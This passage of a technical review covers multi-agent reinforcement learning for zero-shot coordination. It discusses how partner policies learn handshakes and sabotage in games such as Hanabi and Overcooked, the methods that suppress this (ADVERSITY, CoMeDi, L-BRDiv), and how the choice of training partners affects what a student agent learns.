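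These "worst-response" policies scored about 23.9 out of 25 with themselves and almost zero with the policies they had trained against. They averaged 2.36 sabotages per game with Rank Bot, 2.17 with Clone Bot, 2.04 with the off-belief policy and 1.14 with Color Bot. Off-belief agents playing with themselves make the same kind of play about 0.06 times per game, through mistakes and risky bets. The worst-response policies also sabotaged games with existing policies they had not trained against, 1.57 times per game.

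The figure for Color Bot is lower because the count misses some harmful plays. A colour hint often leaves open whether a card is playable, so few plays meet the strict definition of sabotage. The policy trained against Color Bot played cards it had no hints about, which hurt the team but did not count as sabotage.

Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, prevents the new policy from detecting whether rewards are reversed. At every training step, the algorithm randomly picks either a copy of the new policy or the existing policy as the partner. It then generates a set of hidden cards that would fit the game so far if the chosen partner's policy had made all the earlier moves. The new policy and the partner each take one action in this hypothetical game. Rewards count as usual if the partner is the copy and are reversed if it is the existing policy. Because the algorithm picks again at the next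 step, the new policy can't use a failed handshake to predict whether the next reward will be reversed.

The resulting policies scored about 24 with themselves and averaged between 1.9 and 9.1 with the existing policies they had trained against. They committed no more than 0.1 sabotages per game with those partners. The worst-response policies had caused 2.67 of the three lost lives per game, while these policies caused 1.42, about half of the three, as one would expect if both players were misunderstanding each other.

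Scores with other partners are further evidence that ADVERSITY policies learn real conventions. An ADVERSITY policy trained against Rank Bot scored 2.2 with Rank Bot, but 19.8 with Color Bot and 20.4 with the off-belief policy. Policies trained this way used colour hints to indicate playable cards, which would explain why this one scored well with Color Bot. The worst-response policy trained against Rank Bot scored only 1.1 with Color Bot and 0.4 with the off-belief policy.

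But this test can mistake a partner for a saboteur when no other policy shares its convention. The ADVERSITY policy trained against the off-belief policy scored no more than about 4 with any of the others, yet policies trained this way averaged only 0.09 sabotages per game. The test can also miss saboteurs, since two of the worst-response policies scored about 10 points with Rank Bot.

### Mixed-play

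ADVERSITY relies on hidden information, so it doesn't work in a game like the original Overcooked, where both players see the whole kitchen. It also takes a lot of computing. Sarkar and colleagues developed a method called CoMeDi for fully visible games. It trains policies one after another, and each new policy A is trained to

maximise J(A, A) − α·J(A, B) + β·M,

where B is the earlier policy that works best with A, and M is the return from a third kind of episode called mixed-play. A mixed-play episode has two parts. Up to a randomly chosen moment, each player's actions come at random from A or B, and the rewards don't count. After that, both players follow A and the rewards count as usual.

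In mixed-play, the cook from the earlier example may find its plate untouched even when it is about to play with its own teammate, and sabotaging the game would then lower its score. Each point lost in cross-play raises the score by α, and each point lost in mixed-play lowers it by β. Whether sabotage raises the score overall therefore depends on these weights and on how often each kind of episode leaves the plate untouched.

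Sarkar and colleagues tested four values of β in the game Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and each must move one or two positions at every step. They earn a point for landing on the same spot, lose a little for landing apart, and incur a penalty if either steps off the line, which ends the game. The game lasts two steps, so a perfect pair earns 2 points. When a policy that can play the game well steps off the line, it is clearly sabotaging. They trained a first policy, which tended to move right, and then trained a second policy with each value of β. As a separate check, they wrote a simple agent that prefers to move left.

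| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first policy | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | With the left-moving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the cross-play score was lowest and the sabotage most obvious. At β = 0.25 no agent stepped off, but the policy still made poor moves to lower its cross-play return. At β = 0.5 self-play was perfect and the result with the left-moving agent was the best. At β = 1 the second policy achieved a perfect score with the first in 24% of games by playing exactly as it did. The designer therefore has to choose a β high enough to prevent sabotage but low enough to avoid duplicate policies.

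The researchers also trained Overcooked students with eight partners each and had 25 people play with them. In a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily bump into each other, teams with the CoMeDi student served an average of 3.68 dishes per game, compared with 2.48 for teams whose student had trained with partners made without mixed-play and 3.25 for people playing with an expert human. The researchers did not count sabotage in Overcooked, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from removing it.

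### Sabotage in a bounded particle world

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, counted sabotage in a population made with CoMeDi. They used a simple world in which two moving points have to meet at one of four places, and added a boundary that ends the episode if either point crosses it, so a saboteur can ruin an episode by leaving. They trained eight agents with each of three methods, paired every agent with the ones before it, and recorded the share of episodes that ended early.

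The average was 59% for LIPO, 9% for CoMeDi and 1.1% for the researchers' own method, XPM-Sim. These figures include a zero for the first agent, which had no earlier agent to sabotage. Without that zero, the averages are about 67%, 11% and 1.3%.

All the CoMeDi sabotage came from the last two agents, at 17.5% and 57%. This may be because the eight agents had only four meeting places to choose from, which left the later ones few ways to be incompatible without sabotaging. The Rational Policy Gradient paper also reports that CoMeDi partners still sabotage.

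XPM-Sim extends mixed-play. CoMeDi switches to self-play at one random moment per episode, while XPM-Sim can simulate self-play from any situation that arises in cross-play. A policy can then sabotage without penalty in fewer situations. The method needs a model of how the game works. The researchers had one for the particle world, and for Overcooked they trained a neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens next.

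The particle experiment probably overstates LIPO's sabotage somewhat. LIPO's agents averaged only 2.1 points in self-play, compared with 30.7 for CoMeDi and 21.5 for XPM-Sim, so some may have crossed the boundary through poor control. But the count excludes any saboteur that stays inside the boundary and keeps away from its partner.

Loo and colleagues did not count sabotage in Overcooked because it is hard to define there. They measured diversity by the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, which was widest for their world-model method, at 12.4 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. But agents that used a handshake to recognize their own partners and sabotaged all others would produce the same gap.

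When two LIPO partners do badly together, it can be hard to tell whether they play differently or one is sabotaging the other. Charakorn and colleagues describe the recipe preferences of eight partners from a single run in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. One preferred chopped onion and another a tomato and lettuce salad, so their preferences really did differ. But two partners shared a preference for tomato and carrot salad, and another two for chopped lettuce. If either pair did badly together, the choice of recipe would not explain it. The partners might have divided the work differently, or one might have sabotaged the other.

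### Conventions that partly work together

Penalising cross-play can also cause a method to miss a real convention. Rahman, Cui and Stone demonstrate this with a game in which each player chooses one of three actions and the pair earns the points shown here.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

There are three conventions, one for each action. A population with all three earns 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 in self-play, and its six cross-play returns add up to 16. A population with action 1 and two copies of action 2 also earns 22 in self-play, but its cross-play returns add up to 12. Any method that subtracts the cross-play sum with a fixed weight therefore scores the population with the duplicate higher, whatever the weight. Including action 3 instead of the duplicate lowers the score because action 3 works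 fairly well with the other two actions, which raises the cross-play sum.

Their alternative, L-BRDiv, requires only that each partner do better with its own teammate than with anyone else's by a set margin, which was 1 point in this game. Action 3 passes because it earns 6 with its own teammate and 4 with the others, while two copies of action 2 fail because they also earn 6 with each other's teammates. During training, the weight on each requirement rises while the requirement is unmet and falls back towards zero once it is met. L-BRDiv found all three conventions, while BRDiv and LIPO found only two. Students trained with its partners did significantly better with unfamiliar partners in three of four games.

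Policies could still meet the requirement by using a handshake, since two policies that both play action 2 but sabotage each other's teammates would easily differ by more than a point. Rahman, Cui and Stone prevented this in the three-action game by letting policies observe nothing about their partners. They did not try to rule out saboteurs in general, because a student might have to work with one.

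## How the make-up of the population changes what is learned

Training pushes a student towards the policy that earns the most on average across all its partners, and bad partners can interfere with this in two ways. They can dilute training by taking up episodes that could have taught the student something, so it learns the same policy more slowly. They can also distort training by changing which policy earns the most on average, so the student learns a different one. Longer training can make up for dilution but not for distortion. The worked examples below illustrate both harms with invented numbers.

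### Dilution

Suppose a fraction u of the training episodes is informative and raises θ, the student's preference for the better action, by g on average, while the other episodes leave θ unchanged on average. The average change per episode is then u·g. If one episode in ten is informative, the average change is a tenth of what it would be if every episode were informative.

Raising the learning rate tenfold restores the size of the signal, but it magnifies the noise as well. What counts is the ratio of signal to noise in the average over a batch of N episodes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the change from one informative episode, and assume that σ is much larger than g. This is realistic in games with hundreds of steps, where a single return rewards or punishes many actions that had nothing to do with it. The ratio then depends on the uninformative episodes:

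- If they are silent, meaning that they never change θ at all, the noise in the average is σ·√(u/N) and the ratio is (g/σ)·√(uN).
- If they are as noisy as the informative ones, the noise is σ/√N and the ratio is (g/σ)·u·√N.

If only a fraction u of the episodes are informative, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant requires the number of episodes, N, to grow as 1/u when the rest are silent and as 1/u² when they are as noisy as the informative ones. At u = 0.1, the student needs 10 times as many episodes in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. More generally, if the uninformative episodes have k times the variance of the informative ones, the factor is (u + (1 − u)k)/u², which is 32.5 at u = 0.1 even when k is only 0.25.

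If every partner blocks the task, an agent can't learn it no matter how long it trains. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this outcome in cooperative games when an algorithm searches for partners that expose a policy's flaws.

### Predicting the return for each partner separately

Whether an uninformative partner adds noise to the student's updates or contributes nothing depends partly on the predicted return that the learning algorithm subtracts from the actual return. Suppose the kitchen with a single order for soup now has a population of 20 partners. Two are servers, who never cook, nine are blockers, and nine are soloists, who always cook and serve the soup without help. If the student cooks half the time, the team succeeds in half of all episodes.

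Suppose the algorithm predicts 0.5 for every partner. An episode with a soloist always scores above the prediction, so the algorithm makes whatever the student did more likely, raising θ by 0.25 if the student cooked and lowering it by 0.25 if it waited. With a blocker, the reverse happens. As before, each episode with a server raises θ by 0.25. In a batch with one episode per partner, the servers add 0.5 to θ, and each of the other 18 partners moves it up or down by 0.25 at random. The total change in θ has the wrong sign in 24% of such batches and is zero in another 17%.

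If the algorithm instead predicts 1 for soloists, 0 for blockers and 0.5 for servers, the 18 uninformative episodes change nothing, and every batch raises θ by 0.5. This fix is easy to make because the algorithm uses the prediction only during training, when the trainer knows who the partner is. It does not work for coin flippers, because their results vary even when the prediction is right.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with environments in place of partners. In its smallest example, a student pulls one of three arms on a slot machine without knowing which of two machines it has. One machine pays 1, 0.9 or 0.8 depending on the arm, and the other pays 0.4, 0.2 or 0. The first arm is best on both. A student that starts by choosing almost at random averages about 0.55 across the two machines, so a shared prediction makes even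 the worst arm look good on the higher-paying machine and even the best arm look bad on the other. Liu and colleagues proved that the student still settles on the best arm eventually, but it gets worse many times along the way.

They then trained agents on 16 video games and gave the level's index number only to the part of the program that predicts returns. In the better of two designs, this raised the average normalised return on new levels by 40.8%. To the student, a frozen partner is part of the environment, so the method should also help with partners, though the study did not test that.

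### Distortion

Suppose the student can either work alone, for a reward of 3, or attempt a joint task with a partner. With a helper, the student gets 10 if it does its part and 0 if it makes a mistake. With a rogue, it loses 20 on every attempt, however well it plays. The student cannot tell helpers from rogues.

A skilled student never fumbles. If a share q of the partners are rogues, its attempts earn an average of

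10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q.

This is more than 3 only when q is below 7/30, or about 23%. In a population of 20, the student should attempt the joint task only if four or fewer of them are rogues.

A beginner who succeeds with helpers 40% of the time earns 4(1 − q) − 20q = 4 − 24q. That is 4 with no rogues, but 2.8 with one rogue among 20 partners, which is less than the beginner would earn alone. The last column of the table gives the success rate with helpers at which an attempt earns as much as working alone.

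| Rogues among 20 partners | Skilled student's attempt | Beginner's attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 30% |
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 2 | 7 | 1.6 | 56% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 4 | 4 | −0.8 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.5 | −2 | none |

With one rogue, training slowly shifts the beginner towards working alone. As it makes fewer attempts, it gets less practice, so it may never acquire the skill that would make attempts worthwhile. A beginner that improves from 40% to 42% before it gives up will go on to master the task, while one that improves more slowly stays at 3 points per episode. A skilled student would average 8.5 points with the same partners, which is 1.5 less than it would earn without the rogue. A beginner that gives up therefore earns 5.5 points per episode less than it could have.

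When the population includes five rogues, even a skilled student does best by working alone. Working alone becomes a mistake if the student later has more trustworthy partners. A training rule that favours partners with low returns would make the problem worse, because it would pair the student with rogues more often than random pairing would.

### Recognising the partner

A student can avoid much of the distortion if it watches its partner before committing to the joint task. Suppose a clue in the partner's opening moves lets the student spot 80% of rogues, but also makes it mistake 10% of helpers for rogues. With one rogue in 20, only 1.2% of the partners it still trusts are rogues. A beginner's attempts with these partners average 3.7 points, so it keeps practising. With five rogues in 20, a skilled student can attempt the task with the partners it trusts and work alone with the rest,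 averaging 6.6 points per episode instead of 3.

Recognition also reduces dilution. If the student treats coin flippers differently from servers, the noisy updates from coin flippers mainly affect how it behaves with coin flippers. In the ideal case, the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/u instead of 1/u², though it still has to wait for an informative partner. Recognition fails if a rogue behaves exactly like a helper until the student commits.

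Predicting the return separately for each partner helps less with distortion than with dilution. The average update doesn't change as long as the student itself can't tell partners apart, so the break-even rates in the table stay the same. But a single loss does less damage. Suppose a beginner attempts the task half the time in a population with one rogue, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the algorithm predicts 2.9 for every partner, one loss of 20 cuts the student's probability of attempting from 50% to 24%. If the algorithm predicts −8.5 for the rogue, the probability falls only to 36%. The rest of the shift towards working alone comes from episodes in which the student is paired with the rogue and works alone, so less depends on one unlucky episode early in training.

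A varied population can give a student a reason to learn to recognize its partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents trained with a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners came to cooperate, while agents trained only with another learner came to defect against each other. In separate tests, agents trained with random fixed strategies could identify an opponent during an episode and adjust to it. The players in this game do not share a reward, so these results are only indirect evidence about cooperative students.

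### Normalising the updates

The advantage is the difference between the actual and the predicted return. Many programs normalise advantages before each update by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. A single extreme return can change both numbers.

A beginner might play one episode with each of 19 helpers and one rogue. In a typical batch, it attempts the joint task with ten helpers, succeeding with four and failing with six, and works on its own in the episodes with the other nine. When paired with the rogue, it works on its own in half of the batches, and in the other half it attempts the joint task and loses 20.

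| | Works alone with the rogue | Attempts the task with the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 3.5 | 2.35 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Normalised advantage of a success | +1.86 | +1.23 |
| Normalised advantage of working alone | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Normalised advantage of the loss | none | −3.60 |
| Total push towards attempting, before dividing | +5.0 | −5.9 |
| Total push towards attempting, after dividing | +1.4 | −0.9 |

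The loss makes each success in the same batch count for a third less, which is a form of dilution. It also moves working alone from slightly worse than average to slightly better. But batches with a loss have a larger standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks their effect more than that of other batches. This changes the combined effect of the two batches from pushing the student towards working alone to pushing it towards attempting the task. Normalising over small batches can therefore weaken distortion by accident.

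The effect disappears in large batches because each contains about the same share of losses. One rogue in 20 then raises the standard deviation from 3.5 to 5.0 in every batch, which shrinks all updates by 30% without changing their direction.

Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each partner is riskier. Every partner then influences a skilled student equally, regardless of how many points are at stake, so the student keeps attempting the joint task until half its partners are rogues. With nine rogues among 20 partners, it would average −3.5 points instead of the 3 it could earn alone.

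Experiments on normalisation come mostly from language models, with prompts in place of partners, and their results differ. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, warn that when a model has nearly mastered its training problems, the advantages are small and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies noise. Without normalisation, their model did about as well in training and better on new problems. Normalisation could harm a student that has mastered most of its population in the same way. But *Magistral* (2025) compared normalising over a batch, normalising per prompt and not normalising, and found no significant difference.

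*EasyPPO* (2026) caps the size of each update to the network that predicts returns, and its idealised analysis shows that this cap bounds the influence of any one outlier. None of these three studies included partners that lower the return on purpose.

### Experiments with different shares of bad partners

Few experiments have directly varied the share of bad partners. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the effect of the training distribution on robustness as under-explored. The closest evidence comes from two older studies of teams in which some members work against the rest.

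In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) simulated a factory where four or eight agents move along conveyor belts, visit machines to complete their tasks and then leave. In each training episode, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents with antagonists, which learned alongside the cooperative agents but aimed to lower the team's reward. The cooperative agents could not tell which of the others were antagonists. The researchers then measured how many of the cooperative agents finished their tasks alongside antagonists from other training runs.

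In the four-agent factory, independent learners coped better with antagonists the more antagonists they had trained with. Agents trained without antagonists never exceeded a 50% completion rate when three quarters of the team were antagonists. But agents trained with 75% antagonists, which Phan and colleagues describe as conservative, completed fewer tasks when paired with agents that had trained in fully cooperative teams. The antagonists tried to get close and block the way, so those trained with them learned to avoid everyone.

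Distortion would produce this result, but dilution could also have done so by leaving these agents with too little practice in cooperating. The study did not test whether longer training would have removed the loss.

The follow-up study, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), compared fixed shares of antagonists with a share drawn at random for each phase of training. The best fixed share depended on team size. With four agents, training without antagonists worked better on average than making half the agents antagonists, but with 16 agents, half was clearly better. A random share came first or second in every version of the factory.

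When all agents but one were antagonists, the remaining agent improved fastest at first, but its performance declined as the antagonists learned to stall it. The researchers argue that too many antagonists can make a task too hard for an agent to learn anything useful. They also scaled down the returns from episodes with many antagonists, in proportion to the number of cooperative agents left, so that episodes with few antagonists would not dominate training.

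*Learning to Contest* (2026) found less sensitivity to the number of bad partners. Agents were trained in groups of six in which some members could take more than their share. Raising the maximum number of these defectors from two to four did not make the policy less robust. A single free-rider was the hardest test, because there is less left to take when several agents defect. These defectors are selfish but do not set out to lower the group's return, so the result may not apply to saboteurs.

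None of these experiments tests the case in the distortion table. In the 2020 factory, even the lowest nonzero share of antagonists put them in every episode, whereas a population with one rogue in 20 gives the student 19 good partners for each bad one. The antagonists also kept learning during training, unlike frozen partners. Whether a few rogues can stop a beginner from learning a skill in a full-size game remains untested.

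### Size, redundancy and coverage

A larger training population can cover more of the behaviour that the agent being trained will meet later, but it leaves less practice with each partner. Partners that call for the same response as others don't add coverage.

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, varied the size of the population in five-player Hanabi. Their method, ScaPT, represents all partners with a single network that has a small separate part for each one, and it rewards partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. They compared it with two older methods for making varied partners, TrajeDi and MEP, run on the same kind of network. The table gives the average score, out of 25, when playing with unfamiliar agents trained by self-play.

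| Partners in training | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods improved as the population grew to eight partners, but did worse with 15. One possible reason is that training was the same length for every population size, so the student had about half as much practice with each of 15 partners as with each of eight. Another is that the partners were also learning, and a shared network may be less able to represent 15 good policies than eight. Each figure comes from only four training runs, and the differences between runs were nearly as large as some of the declines.

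In the same study, when the researchers removed the reward for acting differently, the five partners soon chose the same action in almost every situation. The student's training scores looked good, but its scores with unfamiliar partners fell. Training scores alone would therefore not have shown that the partners had become redundant.

In Overcooked, a much larger population still helped. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained students with 5 to 75 partners in a difficult kitchen and tested them with 25 others. They compared the usual single student with a method that groups the training partners by how well they play together and trains a specialist for each group. During a game, the method infers the new partner's intentions from its behaviour and switches to the specialist for the most similar group. Both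 methods improved as the population grew, but the specialists improved more.

A small guessing game in the same study suggests why. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other guesses the number. A right guess earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and either player can pass for zero. The number is revealed after each of 16 rounds, so the guesser can work out its partner's code. A single student did about as well as the specialists when there were few training partners, but fell behind when there were more because it settled on one way of playing that worked tolerably with everyone. This resembles the distortion example, but no partner here was a rogue, so variety alone can favour a safe, general policy over one that adapts. The specialists' advantage may also come partly from training several policies instead of one.

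*PopGen*, which uses a language model to write varied partners as programs, includes the experiment that best separates redundancy from coverage. The researchers filled the eight places in each Overcooked population with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners, adding copies where needed, and kept the amount of training the same. They repeated the experiment five times for each number, with newly generated partners each time, and tested the students with handwritten partners.

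Every student trained with one or two distinct partners earned close to nothing with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst test partner rose sharply, to up to 39 points, or about two soups. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average score over all test partners by 34%, and further partners made little difference. The measured variety of the population also levelled off after four, which suggests that four partners covered most of the useful roles in this kitchen. *ConventionPlay* likewise found large gains up to a moderate population size and small ones after that, though the size at which the gains shrank depended on the game.

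Increasing the number of distinct partners from one to eight cut each partner's share of the training population from 100% to 12.5%, with no sign that this dilution outweighed the gain in coverage. But all the partners were meant to play sensibly. *PopGen* argues that incoherent partners would add noise and teach the student habits that are useless with realistic partners, but the experiment did not include any incoherent partners to test this.

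A gap in coverage can also prevent a student from learning a basic skill. In the same study, partners trained by self-play mostly fetched onions, so the students that trained with them rarely had to. When these students met the hand-written partners, they put no onions in the pot, and they earned no reward with at least one of those partners.

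## Choosing which partner to train with next

In the usual two-stage recipe, every partner is equally likely to play the next episode. A trainer can instead score the partners during training and pick high-scoring ones more often, without changing the population. This reduces dilution if the scoring method favors informative partners, but a poor method can give saboteurs half of the training episodes.

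### Four rules and six partners

Suppose the trainer draws each partner with a probability proportional to its score. Four rules for the score cover most of the methods in use:

- The uniform rule gives every partner the same score.
- The lowest-return rule gives a partner a higher score the less the student earns with it.
- The regret rule scores a partner by its cooperative regret, which is how much more the best response would earn with that partner than the student does.
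- The learnability rule scores a partner by p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate.

In symbols, the cooperative regret of a student π with a partner is

regret(π, partner) = max over π′ of J(π′, partner) − J(π, partner).

Wang and colleagues point out that, on a fixed set of partners, maximising average return is the same as minimising average regret. The best response's return with each partner is a constant, and subtracting constants doesn't change which policy has the best average. The choice between return and regret therefore makes no difference under the uniform rule, and matters only when the trainer uses one of them to select the next partner.

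This example uses a population of six partners in a game that the pair either wins or loses. The student always wins with a partner it has mastered and wins half the time with one it has half learned. It always loses with a constant saboteur, as any policy would. It also always loses with a handshake saboteur, which sabotages anyone who misses its opening signal, and with a good-faith partner whose convention it has not learned. Every policy wins half the time with the coin-flip partner, by luck. The table shows each partner's share of episodes. The lowest-return rule scores each partner as 1 minus the student's success rate.

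| Partner | Student's success | Best response's success | Uniform | Lowest return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 1 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Constant saboteur | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Handshake saboteur | 0 | 1 | 16.7% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Unlearned convention | 0 | 1 | 16.7% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
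| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 0% | 50% |

The student can learn something useful only from the half-learned partner and the unlearned convention. Together they get 33% of the episodes under the uniform rule, 37.5% under the lowest-return rule, 50% under the learnability rule and 60% under the regret rule. The lowest-return rule gives half the episodes to the two saboteurs. The regret rule avoids the constant saboteur but gives the handshake saboteur 40% of the episodes. The learnability rule avoids both saboteurs, but it gives half the episodes to the coin flip and none to the unlearned convention, so the student has no chance to learn it.

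These blind spots get worse as the student improves. A partner that the student can't master keeps its score while the others lose theirs, so its share of the episodes grows. Suppose the student masters the half-learned partner and, if the rule lets it practise, the new convention. The lowest-return rule then gives 80% of the episodes to the saboteurs and 20% to the coin flip. The regret rule gives every episode to the handshake saboteur, and the learnability rule gives every episode to the coin flip. Under the uniform rule, no partner gets more than one episode in six.

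The student's return is 0 with both the handshake saboteur and the partner that follows an unlearned convention, and the best response's return is 1 with both. A rule based only on these two returns must therefore treat the partners alike. A trainer could distinguish them by also measuring the return of any policy that adapts during an episode. In the ten-pull lever game, for example, the copying policy did far better with the partner that follows an unlearned convention than with the handshake saboteur.

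High regret also doesn't guarantee quick learning, because a student that keeps losing gets no learning signal until it wins by accident. The learnability rule starts to favour a partner only after the student has begun to win occasionally. At a success rate of 10%, the partner's score is 0.09, about a third of the maximum.

### Favouring partners with low returns

The lowest-return rule came into wide use with maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP). In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) first train a varied population and then train a student with it, choosing difficult partners more often.

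To encourage variety, MEP gives the partners a bonus for population entropy, which measures how unpredictable an action is when it is drawn from the average of all the partners' policies. Suppose there are two partners and two actions, left and right. If both partners always go left, the entropy is zero. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the average policy is fifty-fifty and the entropy reaches its maximum, 0.69. But two partners that each toss a coin at every step have the same average policy and get the same bonus. Only the task reward discourages partners from acting at random to get the bonus.

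The entropies that Zhao and colleagues measured suggest that this can happen. In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, population entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79 at the two largest weights they tried, which is the highest possible entropy for Overcooked's six actions. On average, then, those partners chose the six actions about equally often, and many of them were probably close to random. A population like that is sparse for almost any student. At a weight of 0.01, the entropy in the same kitchen was 1.15.

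If the second stage samples partners uniformly, a student that maximises its average return may concentrate on easy partners, who bring in the most reward, and neglect difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose drawing each partner with a probability inversely proportional to the student's return with it. If the student earns 100 with one partner and 20 with another, it trains with the second five times as often. In the extreme case, the trainer always picks the most difficult partner, and the student maximises its lowest return instead of its average.

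Maximising the student's lowest return guarantees that it will do at least that well with every partner in the population. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a human whose play is close enough to that of some partner in the population. But the guarantee is worthless if one partner always sabotages the task, because the lowest return is then whatever that partner allows, and improving with the other partners doesn't raise it.

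Dividing by the return fails when the return is zero or negative. In practice, Zhao and colleagues rank the n partners, with rank n for the lowest return, and draw partner i with probability

rankᵢ^β / (rank₁^β + … + rankₙ^β).

The exponent β sets the strength of the preference, and β = 0 gives the uniform rule. With the six partners in the table and β = 1, the two saboteurs together get 48% of the episodes and the mastered partner gets 5%. Ranking also limits the influence of extreme returns, because the last-place partner has the same rank whether it loses the team 20 points or 2,000.

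Even so, ranking can make a tolerable number of rogues harmful. In the earlier example with 20 partners, the student earned 3 points by working alone, and attempts at the joint task earned 10 with a helper and lost 20 with a rogue. A single rogue gets 5% of the episodes under the uniform rule, and a beginner's attempts average 2.8 points. With ranking and β = 1, the rogue gets 9.5% and the beginner's average falls to 1.7. With β = 5, the rogue gets 26%, which is above the 23% at which even a skilled student does better by working alone.

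But a skilled student might not give up for good. Once it works alone with everybody, it earns 3 with every partner, and the rogue loses its priority. Attempting the task then becomes worthwhile again, so the student could alternate between trying and giving up. The beginner has no reason to try again, because its attempts earn less than 3 even when the rogue gets 5% of the episodes.

In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, the student cooked with a model of human play, and both the entropy bonus and the prioritised sampling improved its results. MEP doesn't reward partners for failing with others, so its populations probably contained few saboteurs. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about populations that do contain saboteurs, such as those made by penalising cross-play.

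Later methods, including *PopGen*, also favour difficult partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You et al.) adapts the choice of training conditions to the student's progress. Ruhdorfer and colleagues group it with MEP as a method that chooses the most difficult partners first.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried this rule with their method, which creates new partners throughout training instead of drawing them from a fixed set. In preliminary experiments, the rule selected partners that acted almost at random, and learning stalled. When they applied it to kitchens as well, it selected kitchens in which nobody could complete an order. They argue that earlier methods avoided the problem because they used populations fixed in advance, which limited how bad a partner could be.

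That protection depends on which partners are in the fixed population. The student can still learn from the worst partner if every member is a reasonable cook, but the lowest-return rule will select any constant saboteur in the population as reliably as it selected the near-random partners.

### Training for the worst mix

Training with difficult partners more often is an informal way to prepare for the worst case. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* formalizes this as a game in which the student chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the probability of each combination of partners to minimize the student's average return. A combination can also include copies of the student, since a team may contain several.

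For a finite set of partners, the paper proves that it doesn't matter whether the student or the opponent chooses first. The proof treats a randomised policy as a random choice among deterministic ones. The average return then depends linearly on the student's probabilities and on the opponent's, so the classic minimax theorem applies. If a student solves the game, no other mix of the same partners can give it a lower average return than the opponent's mix does. During training, the algorithm adjusts the student's policy slightly to raise the return and adjusts the mix slightly to lower it.

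The opponent can aim for the highest regret instead of the lowest return, and the choice matters a great deal when some partners are rogues. One example is the same joint task with a skilled student that can't tell helpers from rogues.

If the student maximizes its lowest return, it never attempts the task, because working alone earns 3 with any mix of partners. If it guards against regret, it compares its return with that of the best response to each partner. Its regret is 7 points when it works alone with a helper and 23 when it attempts the task with a rogue. To minimize its largest regret, the student attempts the task 7 times in 30, or about 23% of the time. It then earns 4.6 on average with a helper and −2.4 with a rogue, and its regret is 5.4 with either. The opponent's worst mix for the student contains 23% rogues, the share at which attempting the task and working alone earn the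 same.

Guarding against the lowest return therefore teaches this student never to cooperate, even if only one partner in a thousand is a rogue. If the student guards against regret instead, it still cooperates sometimes but occasionally takes a heavy loss. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* recommends using the lowest return when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible.

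Selecting partners by lowest return is as useless here as in MEP when one of them is a constant saboteur, since the opponent can put all the probability on that partner. Selecting by regret avoids this partner, because no agent could have done better with it. An opponent that maximises regret still favours a handshake saboteur, as in the table.

The paper's training partners differed in how much weight they gave to the rewards of others and how averse they were to losses. They trained together in groups of different sizes so that each group could develop its own habits. The experiments covered simple games and cooking tasks from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Students trained against the worst mix were more robust than those trained by self-play, by fictitious play or with a uniform mix of the same partners, even when the test partners adapted to them.

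The comparison with the uniform mix is the most useful, because both students trained with the same partners and differed only in how often they met each one. But the floor on the student's performance applies only to mixes of the training partners, so an unfamiliar saboteur can still push the student below it. The partners also had preferences that gave them no reason to fail on purpose with strangers. The experiments therefore support choosing the mix carefully, but they don't show how well the method works when partners use a handshake.

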